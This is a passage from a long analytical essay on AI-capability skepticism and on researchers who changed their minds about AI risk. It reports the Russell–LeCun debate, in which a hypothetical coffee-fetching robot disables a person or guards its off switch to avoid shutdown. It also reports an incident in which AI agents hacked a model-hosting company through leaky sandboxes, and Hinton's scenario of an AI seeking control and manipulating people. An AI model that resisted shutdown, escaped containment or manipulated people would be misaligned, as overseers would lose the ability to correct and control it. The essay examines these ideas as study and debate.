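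Marcus's priorities changed a lot between 2018 and 2022, though his technical complaints changed little. In 2018 he warned that hype could lead to disappointment and another "AI winter", in which funding dries up. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, he warned in Scientific American about a flood of cheap, convincing falsehoods. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had just banned ChatGPT's answers because so many looked right but were wrong. Marcus wanted other sites to follow, and he suggested that governments might have to treat malicious, mass-produced misinformation like libel. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to require safety reviews before AI systems are released, like those for new drugs.

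He had a reason to want rules because he believed larger models wouldn't cure the errors, so the public couldn't just wait for the next version. That reason is weaker now that the errors are rarer, although people may also check a model less carefully once it is usually right. The case for rules against deliberate misinformation never depended on the errors persisting, since a better model is more useful to a propagandist.

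### LeCun and the moved table

Everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, LeCun argued that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it.

ChatGPT came out ten months later and could answer the question. People had discussed LeCun's example online by then, so the answer may have been in the training text, but models also get variations right, such as a cup on a tray on a trolley. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact from text only if someone has written it down. People rarely state that things move with whatever they are resting on, but they write many stories about trays, lorries and ships, and a model that has learned the rule will predict those stories better.

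LeCun's general argument is better than his example. He worked for more than ten years on predicting video, hoping that a system that could do this would learn that the world is three-dimensional and contains separate objects. Predicting video turned out to be much harder than predicting text. A vocabulary is finite, so a language model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable.

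LeCun says scientists get around such problems by ignoring detail. For example, they can use the gas law to predict pressure from temperature without tracking any molecules. He wants machines to do the same, using a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One network turns the input into an abstract summary, and another predicts the next summary instead of the next frame. Engineers train both together, and have to stop the first from producing the same summary for everything, which would make prediction easy but useless. If the system also takes actions into account, it becomes a world model. It predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action, and it can search for a series of actions that leads to a goal. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't do this kind of search.

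In 2024 he added a comparison of quantities. A large language model had learned from about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of two bytes each:

*10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes*

A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data from the eyes at 20 million bytes a second:

*16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes*

So the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data. But most of what reaches the eye is repetition, and a page of text may be more informative than an hour of looking at a wall. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still learn how tables work.

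LeCun also argued that errors must accumulate in long answers. If each word has an independent chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Models now write working programs longer than that. The formula assumes that mistakes can't be corrected, but models can go back and fix them.

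LeCun still thinks general AI is possible. In 2026 he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day match people in every domain. He dislikes the word "general" only because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun was calm about AI takeover mostly for a different reason. In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because both helped our ancestors to reproduce. They pointed to orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary, and whose females don't seek dominance. Machines haven't gone through natural selection, they argued, so they have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in. They were more concerned about weapons, unemployment, inequality and failures in systems that lives depend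 on.

Stuart Russell answered LeCun on Facebook with Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. He described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables that person. A forum user preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

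Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button, without any hatred or instinct for survival.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 for disabling people would be enough. He said designers could also add further penalties when problems appeared and build specialised machines to stop any robots that went wrong. Zador thought that attacking people would be a poor strategy anyway, because they would fight back, and that a robot powerful enough not to care could put a force field around its off switch instead.

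Russell pointed out that this should also be avoided. Penalties are difficult to rely on because a robot penalized for harming people, but not for guarding the switch, will guard the switch. Its designers must either anticipate every such behavior or find a way to give the robot an incentive to accept correction.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell cited this as a case in which intelligent designers had given the wrong objective to a system that was powerful because it reached billions of people. LeCun thought such mistakes were normal in a new technology and that engineers would correct them, as they had after early jetliners lost their wings. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied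 with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not.

Almost none of LeCun's arguments in this debate depend on machines being limited. His article with Zador even imagines a world war fought by superintelligent robots that remain under human command. He brought up capability only near the end, when he remarked that without the beginnings of a design they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

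LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years, to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. He had held that view for years before he had investors, but he now has a large financial interest in it.

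That same month, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and horribly designed.

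He may well be right about the cause. But Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its designers asked. LeCun's confidence in 2019 depended on builders being competent enough to include good safeguards, and by 2026 he was saying that a leading company had failed to do so. The hack was very far from a takeover, and OpenAI can repair its sandboxes, so it is weak evidence about extinction. It is fairly good evidence, though, against the assumption that nobody would be so careless.

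### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tried to explain why people keep expecting general AI too soon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she listed four fallacies:

1. Success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. She repeats an old joke that, by this reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
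2. Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
3. If researchers describe a program with words such as "understand", it probably does something like what people do.
4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or emotions.

Mitchell's second point still holds, since housework is harder for robots than calculus is for language models. Her first has held up less well, because language models gained a wide range of other abilities as they got better at predicting the next word, which had looked like a narrow task. She was right that the inference was bad, but its conclusion could still be true.

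The fourth fallacy Mitchell described bears directly on the risk that worries Bostrom and Russell, a machine with superhuman skill and a foolish goal. Mitchell doubted that anyone could separate intelligence from common sense, emotions and a sense of self. Zador and LeCun accepted the separation and found it reassuring, because people would choose the goals. Mitchell and LeCun therefore both rejected the fear of takeover, but for incompatible reasons. The hack of Hugging Face counts somewhat against Mitchell, because the agents were quite skilled but had no sense of where to stop.

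### Companies, regulation and open research

Doubts about language models gave Bender, Marcus and LeCun a reason not to make a takeover by such systems their top priority. The risks they prioritized instead depended much more on whom they trusted than on these doubts.

Bender and colleagues asked who benefits from large models and who is harmed by them. They wrote that people in the Maldives may lose their islands to rising seas, while companies train huge models for English and nothing comparable for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Google soon gave them another reason for distrust. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, it fired co-author Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, because she refused to take her name off it. Google said she had resigned.

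Marcus objected less to the industry itself. He had sold one AI company to Uber and started another with Rodney Brooks. But he didn't think companies would regulate themselves, and he wanted governments to do it.

LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but not research. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, and that some companies wanted it to keep out competitors. He defends open publication partly because it lets outsiders test results, which stops researchers from fooling themselves. He also thinks human-level AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and that no small group working in secret will make them all. When Manyika raised safety and geopolitics, LeCun conceded that a country could publish less, but said this would slow the country down.

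His view of capability partly supports his case for openness. If today's models are a dead end, publishing them gives away little that could lead to a dangerous superintelligence, though it may still help fraudsters and propagandists. Bender and her co-authors also wanted openness, but mainly about training data, so that outsiders could hold the builders to account.

Bender, Marcus and LeCun clashed over Meta's Galactica in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers, and users of its online demonstration soon had it writing authoritative-sounding nonsense, including a history of bears in space. Bender mocked Meta for offering access to humanity's knowledge through a program that made things up. Marcus thought it would fill the world with fake science. LeCun compared it to driver assistance because it would help authors write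 their papers while leaving them in charge. When Meta took the demonstration down after three days, he complained that people could no longer have some fun by casually misusing it.

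## 2022 to 2025: new proofs and experiments said to rule out general AI

Bender, Marcus and LeCun doubted particular methods. Between 2022 and 2025, as language models became everyday tools, other researchers reported limits that seemed more fundamental. Landgrebe and Smith based their argument on the mathematics of complex systems, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues based theirs on the theory of how long computations take. A team at Apple found that reasoning models available at the time failed at puzzles sold as toys.

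### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) presents the book as an answer to Elon Musk, who forecast in 2020 that AI would surpass people within five years and become "an immortal dictator". Smith thought overcoming the barriers to such AI would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) left the core argument unchanged in the second edition. A contestant in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best technical, book-length case against imminent AI doom and chose this book.

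An earlier version of the argument is short enough to check line by line. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned like this:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the way people behave in dialogue.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. A machine has to emulate human dialogue to have general intelligence.
4. So there can be no AGI.

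Three years later ChatGPT was holding conversations with millions of people. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that it emulates dialogue only in part, but then the third step must refer to complete emulation. Few definitions of general AI require that, and a machine could do most of the world's office work while still conversing in ways that no person would.

Landgrebe and Smith's later argument covers the whole mind. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, react differently in different contexts and have no stable range of possible states. They think the mind is a complex system, and that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

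This is why Landgrebe and Smith hold that good results on past data guarantee nothing about new cases. They are right, but how much this matters depends on how many new cases differ from the training data. Suppose a system gets 2% of familiar cases wrong, and one future case in ten is unlike anything in its training. If it fails on all of those, its total error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 12%. That error rate would be far too high for surgery but low enough for fraud. To prove that trained systems can never do well on new cases, rather than that they might not, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that unfamiliar cases are very common and that the systems fail on nearly all of them.

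They also accept that human brains respond well to such cases without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But brains have also learned from a limited past. If brains can handle these cases, unpredictability alone does not prevent every system that learns from experience from doing so. Their argument therefore depends on another difference between brains and computers, and the one they give is that nobody can write down the mathematics of a brain.

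### From "cannot be modelled" to "cannot be matched"

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection that nobody has to write down the mathematics of a brain to build a language model, because training finds the parameters. They reply that the trained network is a huge implicit model, and that even such a model cannot capture a complex system as a whole.

But a machine can match a person's performance without emulating that person's mind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without any model of Lee's brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a computer's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison counts against their argument, because computers forecast the weather much better than a person looking at the sky, even though the atmosphere is a complex system and every forecast of it is partial.

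Another reason they give for insisting on the whole system is that drink or mental illness can impair the mind by disrupting only part of the brain. This shows that brains depend on their parts, but not that a machine would need the same parts to think.

Landgrebe and Smith's objections to two theoretical arguments for general AI are stronger. One argument starts from the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems don't provide a way to find the right network by training, and that they assume a fixed function. The other argument is that the brain is a physical system, and that a universal (quantum) computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, call the claim about simulation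 a conjecture. They add that using it would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are right that neither argument provides a way to build general AI, but engineers were not relying on either of them.

Landgrebe and Smith's boldest claim is a testable prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences they have not seen, if examiners keep writing new questions and keep them out of training data. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that uses private code. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems when it came out, against more than 70% on an older public test, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that the new problems were also harder. A system that could not cope with anything new would have scored close to zero. AI systems also found proofs of famous open problems in 2026, which they could not have copied.

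Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2023 that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically either. Samuel took comfort in machines' lack of a will in 1960, and Wiener's bottle factory example is still the answer to that argument. Landgrebe and Smith do take one risk seriously, which is unreviewed work. They call language models very effective for programming if someone checks the output carefully.

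### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant their opponents much more. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a kind of computation, so a computer could in principle do it. But they deny that anyone could find the right program in practice, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

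Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to train a program to behave like a person. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The problem is as follows:

- Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution *D*. Each one pairs a situation *s*, described in at most *n* bits, with something a person might do in it.
- Of all possible behaviours *B*, a smaller set *Bₛ* counts as human-like in situation *s*.
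- Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that does slightly better than guessing:

*probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)*

If 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia has to beat that by the margin *ε(n)*. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than some power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success also shrinks no faster than some power of *n*.

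Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*. With *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people:

1. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
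2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.
3. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the programs it produces on fresh strings.
4. If the best program beats chance, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't. Ingenia's method has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible.
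5. So Ingenia has no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it. They call existing systems decoys and say these systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The problem is in the third step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to Hirahara's strings. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. The proof holds only if the method has to work on every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. But then the theorem is that no fast method can learn all such distributions, which computer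 scientists already believed.

The two claims look alike, but they differ in order:

- *Proved:* for every fast learning method, there is some source of data that defeats it.
- *Needed:* there is one source of data, human behaviour, that defeats every fast learning method.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if valid, would also rule out things computers already do. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, changes no line of the mathematics. The proof would then imply that computers cannot learn to classify those photographs, which they have done since 2012. The same substitution would also imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

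Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely produce strings of words that break every rule of grammar. A learning method can use this structure if its design suits it, as the design of image-recognition networks suits photographs. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn despite its structure. They could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. For instance, people can encrypt messages with secret random keys, and no learner could predict the result. But other people couldn't predict it either, so failing to do so would hardly show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

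The theorem could overstate the real difficulty, although van Rooij and colleagues claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make it a minimum estimate. They made the problem easier by supplying perfect data, but may have made it much harder by placing no limits on what the data could be.

Existing language models are evidence for Guerzhoy's position. They correctly predict the next word of human text, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, far more often than they would by guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that their theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complicated, and that stricter tests keep revealing differences between models and people. No finite set of results can strictly refute a theorem about growth. But van Rooij and colleagues required only that a system do noticeably better than guessing, and they wrote that existing systems fail to do even that.

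Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that general AI is possible. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts the main sceptical arguments by the limit they invoke. It classes many of them, including LeCun's about world models, as claims that language models can't learn what they need from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy notes that these arguments also depend on the unproven assumption, held by most computer scientists, that certain problems have no fast solution.

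Van Rooij and colleagues warn mostly of dangers to science, and do not mention loss of control to a machine. They argue that psychologists who treat decoys as models of the mind, or use them in place of human subjects, will end up with an impoverished picture of people. Olivia Guest, one of the six, also warns in an article from Radboud University that leaving theoretical work to AI could deskill future scientists and let in pseudoscientific ideas. The six add that companies replace workers with AI only by relying on other workers, whom they hide, pay poorly and treat badly. They also object to AI as an ideology that favours replacing people, women in particular.

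These worries mostly still hold even though the proof fails. The Radboud article compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict high water long before anyone knew what caused tides. A model that predicted human behaviour perfectly might still explain nothing about it, and researchers would have even more reason to mistake it for an explanation.

### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported an experiment on reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Scores on published mathematics tests may be too high if the questions were in the training data, so they used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move.

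| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which accuracy had mostly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue pieces along a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
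| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with *n* | About 30 blocks for some models, fewer for others |

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' scores collapsed, these models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. On two of the puzzles, the reasoning models were also tested with the solving algorithm supplied, and they still failed at about the same puzzle size.

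Critics replied that the models had run out of space to write their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, makes this objection. It also argues that the evaluation confused reasoning with typing out an answer, and faults it for using puzzles without checking that they had solutions. According to *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), some models wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop there to keep the answer short, and the Apple team counted this as a failure to reason.

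If a move takes roughly ten tokens to write down, the 255 moves for 8 disks take about 2,500 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, so lack of space can't explain the collapse at 8 disks. The 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens. That list fits once but not twice, and the instructions told the models to write out the complete list whenever they considered a solution. With 15 disks, even one list is far too long. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers with more than 12 disks and pointed out that in the 8-disk puzzle the first wrong move usually came after only 40 or 50 moves.

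The objection about impossible puzzles was right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three, so a model that failed to find one had made no mistake. The team removed these cases too. But the models were already failing with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

Another explanation, that small errors add up over a long list of moves as LeCun's formula predicts, does not fully account for the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. An error rate of 0.2% a move would give it a 94% chance of getting through 31 moves and a 60% chance of getting through 255. It scored close to zero on the 255-move puzzle, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. This supports the Apple team's view that something besides length was going wrong.

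They suspected that River Crossing was so difficult because the web contains few examples with several pairs. The paper, which Landgrebe and Smith cite, is the best evidence here for their view, but it concerns models from early 2025, each working without tools. In November 2025 researchers at the company Cognizant reported solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, all 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. This shows that people can build a reliable system out of an unreliable model, though not that a single model could solve the puzzle unaided.

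Models that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi more easily, since a program of about ten lines works at any size. The Apple team deliberately ruled this out. They compared the restriction to a mathematics exam, where a teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration, not whether software can do it. That is fair for a study of reasoning, but a judgement of risk should be based on tests of the system people will actually use, including its tools.

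Shojaee and colleagues drew no conclusion about the risk of catastrophe. They asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code or coordinate several tools if it could not reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Their results give users a reason for caution, because the failures were hard to predict. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before the 50th move with 12.

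### Worst cases and harmful cases

Computer scientists have long known that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in practice. One example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions. No known method solves every case quickly, but chip designers routinely solve cases with many thousands of variables, because real circuits have structure. A worst-case theorem rules out a method guaranteed to be fast on every possible input, but it implies very little about the inputs designers actually have.

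Someone who wants to do harm doesn't need an AI system that always succeeds. If a system breaks into a computer on only 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In Apple's experiment, one wrong move made the whole solution wrong, but an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

People who promise that a system will behave well in every situation do need a guarantee. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that good results on past cases guarantee nothing about new ones, then good results on safety tests don't guarantee that a system will behave well in new situations.

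## 2023 to 2025: who changed their minds, and who did not

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter, three of the best-known people in the field, had all thought that general AI was a long way off. By the summer of 2023, while Landgrebe, van Rooij and others were arguing that nobody could build it, all three had said publicly that it might be close. If beliefs about capability shape what researchers worry about, these three researchers' worries should have changed too.

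### Hinton's thirty to fifty years

Hinton, who did much of the early work on deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, had been a timeline sceptic. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in AI Business, *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*).

GPT-4 and similar models changed his mind. Fortune (2024) traces his alarm to a chatbot that correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny. In May 2023 he said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become cleverer than people, as Fortune (2023) reports. He gave his reasons at a conference that month, which Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports. They go roughly like this:

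1. A large language model has far fewer connections than a brain but knows perhaps a thousand times as much.
2. Many copies of a model can run at once, and whatever one copy learns, the others can have immediately. A person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to others slowly.
3. If people let such a system set its own subgoals, it will find that more control helps with almost any goal.
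4. A system much cleverer than us, which has read all of Machiavelli, could get people to act for it even if it controlled nothing directly.

The first two steps are judgements about capability, and the third is Bostrom's instrumental convergence. The first step is rather impressionistic, since nobody has measured "a thousand times as much". A system that knows more facts than a person may also still plan worse.

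Hinton left Google that month, partly because he was 75 and partly so that he could speak freely. He didn't accuse the company of wrongdoing, and he admitted that he had no simple solution. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes his campaign since then to persuade governments, companies and the public of the danger. He has also warned about fake text, images and video, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

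### Bengio's winter

In August 2023, Bengio described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. For most of his career he had not thought about how people might misuse his research, because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He now called this "wrong and short-sighted", and added that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

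ChatGPT was the turning point. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to it and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He found it very hard to accept that work he had thought would benefit humanity might be catastrophic.

Bengio had previously worried about other AI risks. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he mentions having discussed discrimination and the concentration of power in a few hands, neither of which requires general AI. He also knew the argument about loss of control, because he had taken part in the 2019 Facebook debate over Russell's coffee robot. The argument had not improved by 2023, but his estimate of how soon it might matter had changed. This makes his case the best evidence of the three that beliefs about capability can drive priorities.

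Yoshua Bengio then led the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the British government commissioned after its November 2023 AI safety summit. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory trying to build AI that answers questions without pursuing its own goals.

### Hofstadter, chess and Chopin

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He expected that a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Strong human players recognise kinds of positions at a glance, and Hofstadter thought a machine would need a similar general ability to abstract.

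Ernest Davis, who later tested GPT-3 with Marcus, reviewed this forecast after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov in 1996. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he called it thoroughly disproved, since Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, yet couldn't determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But Davis thought Kasparov's win proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the program was weak and exploited it. An improved Deep Blue, which still couldn't step back from the game, won the rematch in 1997.

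Hofstadter was right that people need abstraction to play great chess, but he assumed there was no other way to play it. Deep Blue instead searched about 200 million positions a second.

Chess programs at first led Douglas Hofstadter to conclude that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and he went on thinking that human intelligence was profound. EMI, a program that composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin, upset him more. When he had a pianist play EMI's mazurka and a real one at a leading music school, many of the teachers thought EMI's was the real Chopin. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers, with his former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell present, that he was terrified. He still doubted that machines would overtake people soon, but he feared that creativity might turn out to be easy to produce mechanically.

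By 2023 Doug Hofstadter had given up his doubt as well. In an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said he had once expected it to take "hundreds of years" for machines to get anywhere near the human mind, so he "wasn't worried about it". Then machines beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. Now part of him guessed five years and part of him twenty. He told Kim he thought about it every day, nearly all the time, and that it was conceivable the machines would destroy us.

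Hofstadter did not campaign or propose a remedy. When Kim asked what people could learn from the discovery of fire, he suggested caution, but added that we may already have set the forest on fire. He also warned of a danger that does not depend on further progress in AI. The Decoder (2023) quotes him as saying that if people come to accept programs with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities, it will undermine "the very nature of truth".

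### What three changes of mind can show

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had all been calm about machines overtaking people mainly because they thought it was far off. They became alarmed after they began expecting it sooner. This is what one would expect if the risk is the chance that general AI arrives multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. Hofstadter fits this pattern less well, since he was frightened in 2014 by something he still thought unlikely.

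But these three cases can't show how often a change of belief changes a researcher's priorities. They are famous partly because the three changed their minds, and journalists don't profile researchers who were mildly surprised by ChatGPT and went back to work. The three also influenced one another. Hinton and Bengio are longtime collaborators, and Hofstadter told Kim that he had watched Hinton say that part of him regretted his life's work. A better study would list people whose views were on record before 2022 and follow all of them. The three cases also don't show that the new estimates are right.

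Others saw the same systems and kept their doubts. LeCun went on calling language models a dead end and saw little danger of takeover. Mitchell heard Hofstadter's fears first-hand at the 2014 meeting but left thinking AI would not reach human level within a century. Ten years later she told El País that the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She also doubted that a superintelligent system would be dangerous, saying she didn't believe it would fail to care about our values.

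Bengio asked how rational colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly, and thought psychology was part of the answer. Turing had a similar suspicion about people who hoped thinking machines were impossible. A researcher who has spent decades building a technology has a strong motive not to believe it is dangerous, but someone who has just had a bad shock may overreact.

### Two statements and a reply

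In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May, according to Brown, but no leading laboratory paused.

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, replied on 31 March that the letter was fearmongering about an imaginary future and hid what companies were doing now. The current harms they named were the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but they wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for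 what their products do.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories, according to Obsolete, a podcast about AI.

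Gebru said in June that talk of existential risk was a diversion by people who had put a lot of money into AI companies. The suspicion is reasonable for Altman, who was still building the technology he was warning about. It fits Hinton less well, since he had just left his job at Google.

The statement sets no date and doesn't mention general AI. Someone who thought extinction unlikely, or a century away, could have signed it, so a signature doesn't show that the signer thought general AI was near.

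### Marcus signs the letter

Gary Marcus signed the March letter although he doubted that general AI was near. He thought people were wrong to equate the risks of AI with those of superintelligence, and he was already worried about "Mediocre AI". A language model that makes one mistake in a thousand is dangerous if it controls infrastructure, and a fraudster can use a model that fails at simple reasoning.

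His argument is sound, but it supports the letter less well than it supports rules about what companies may release, which he asked the US Senate for two months later. A pause in training would have left GPT-4 in use, which was the kind of unreliable, widely available system that worried him.

His doubts about timing lasted. In September 2026, he responded to an insider named Coxon, who had given an alarming account of two leading laboratories. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but that the account was still "disconcerting (and plausible)".

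### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

The computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues, one of them a vice president at Google, made a detailed case that extinction is a distraction in July 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue in this way:

1. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, funders have only so much money, and researchers can study only so many problems.
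2. People also take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention tends to gather in one place.
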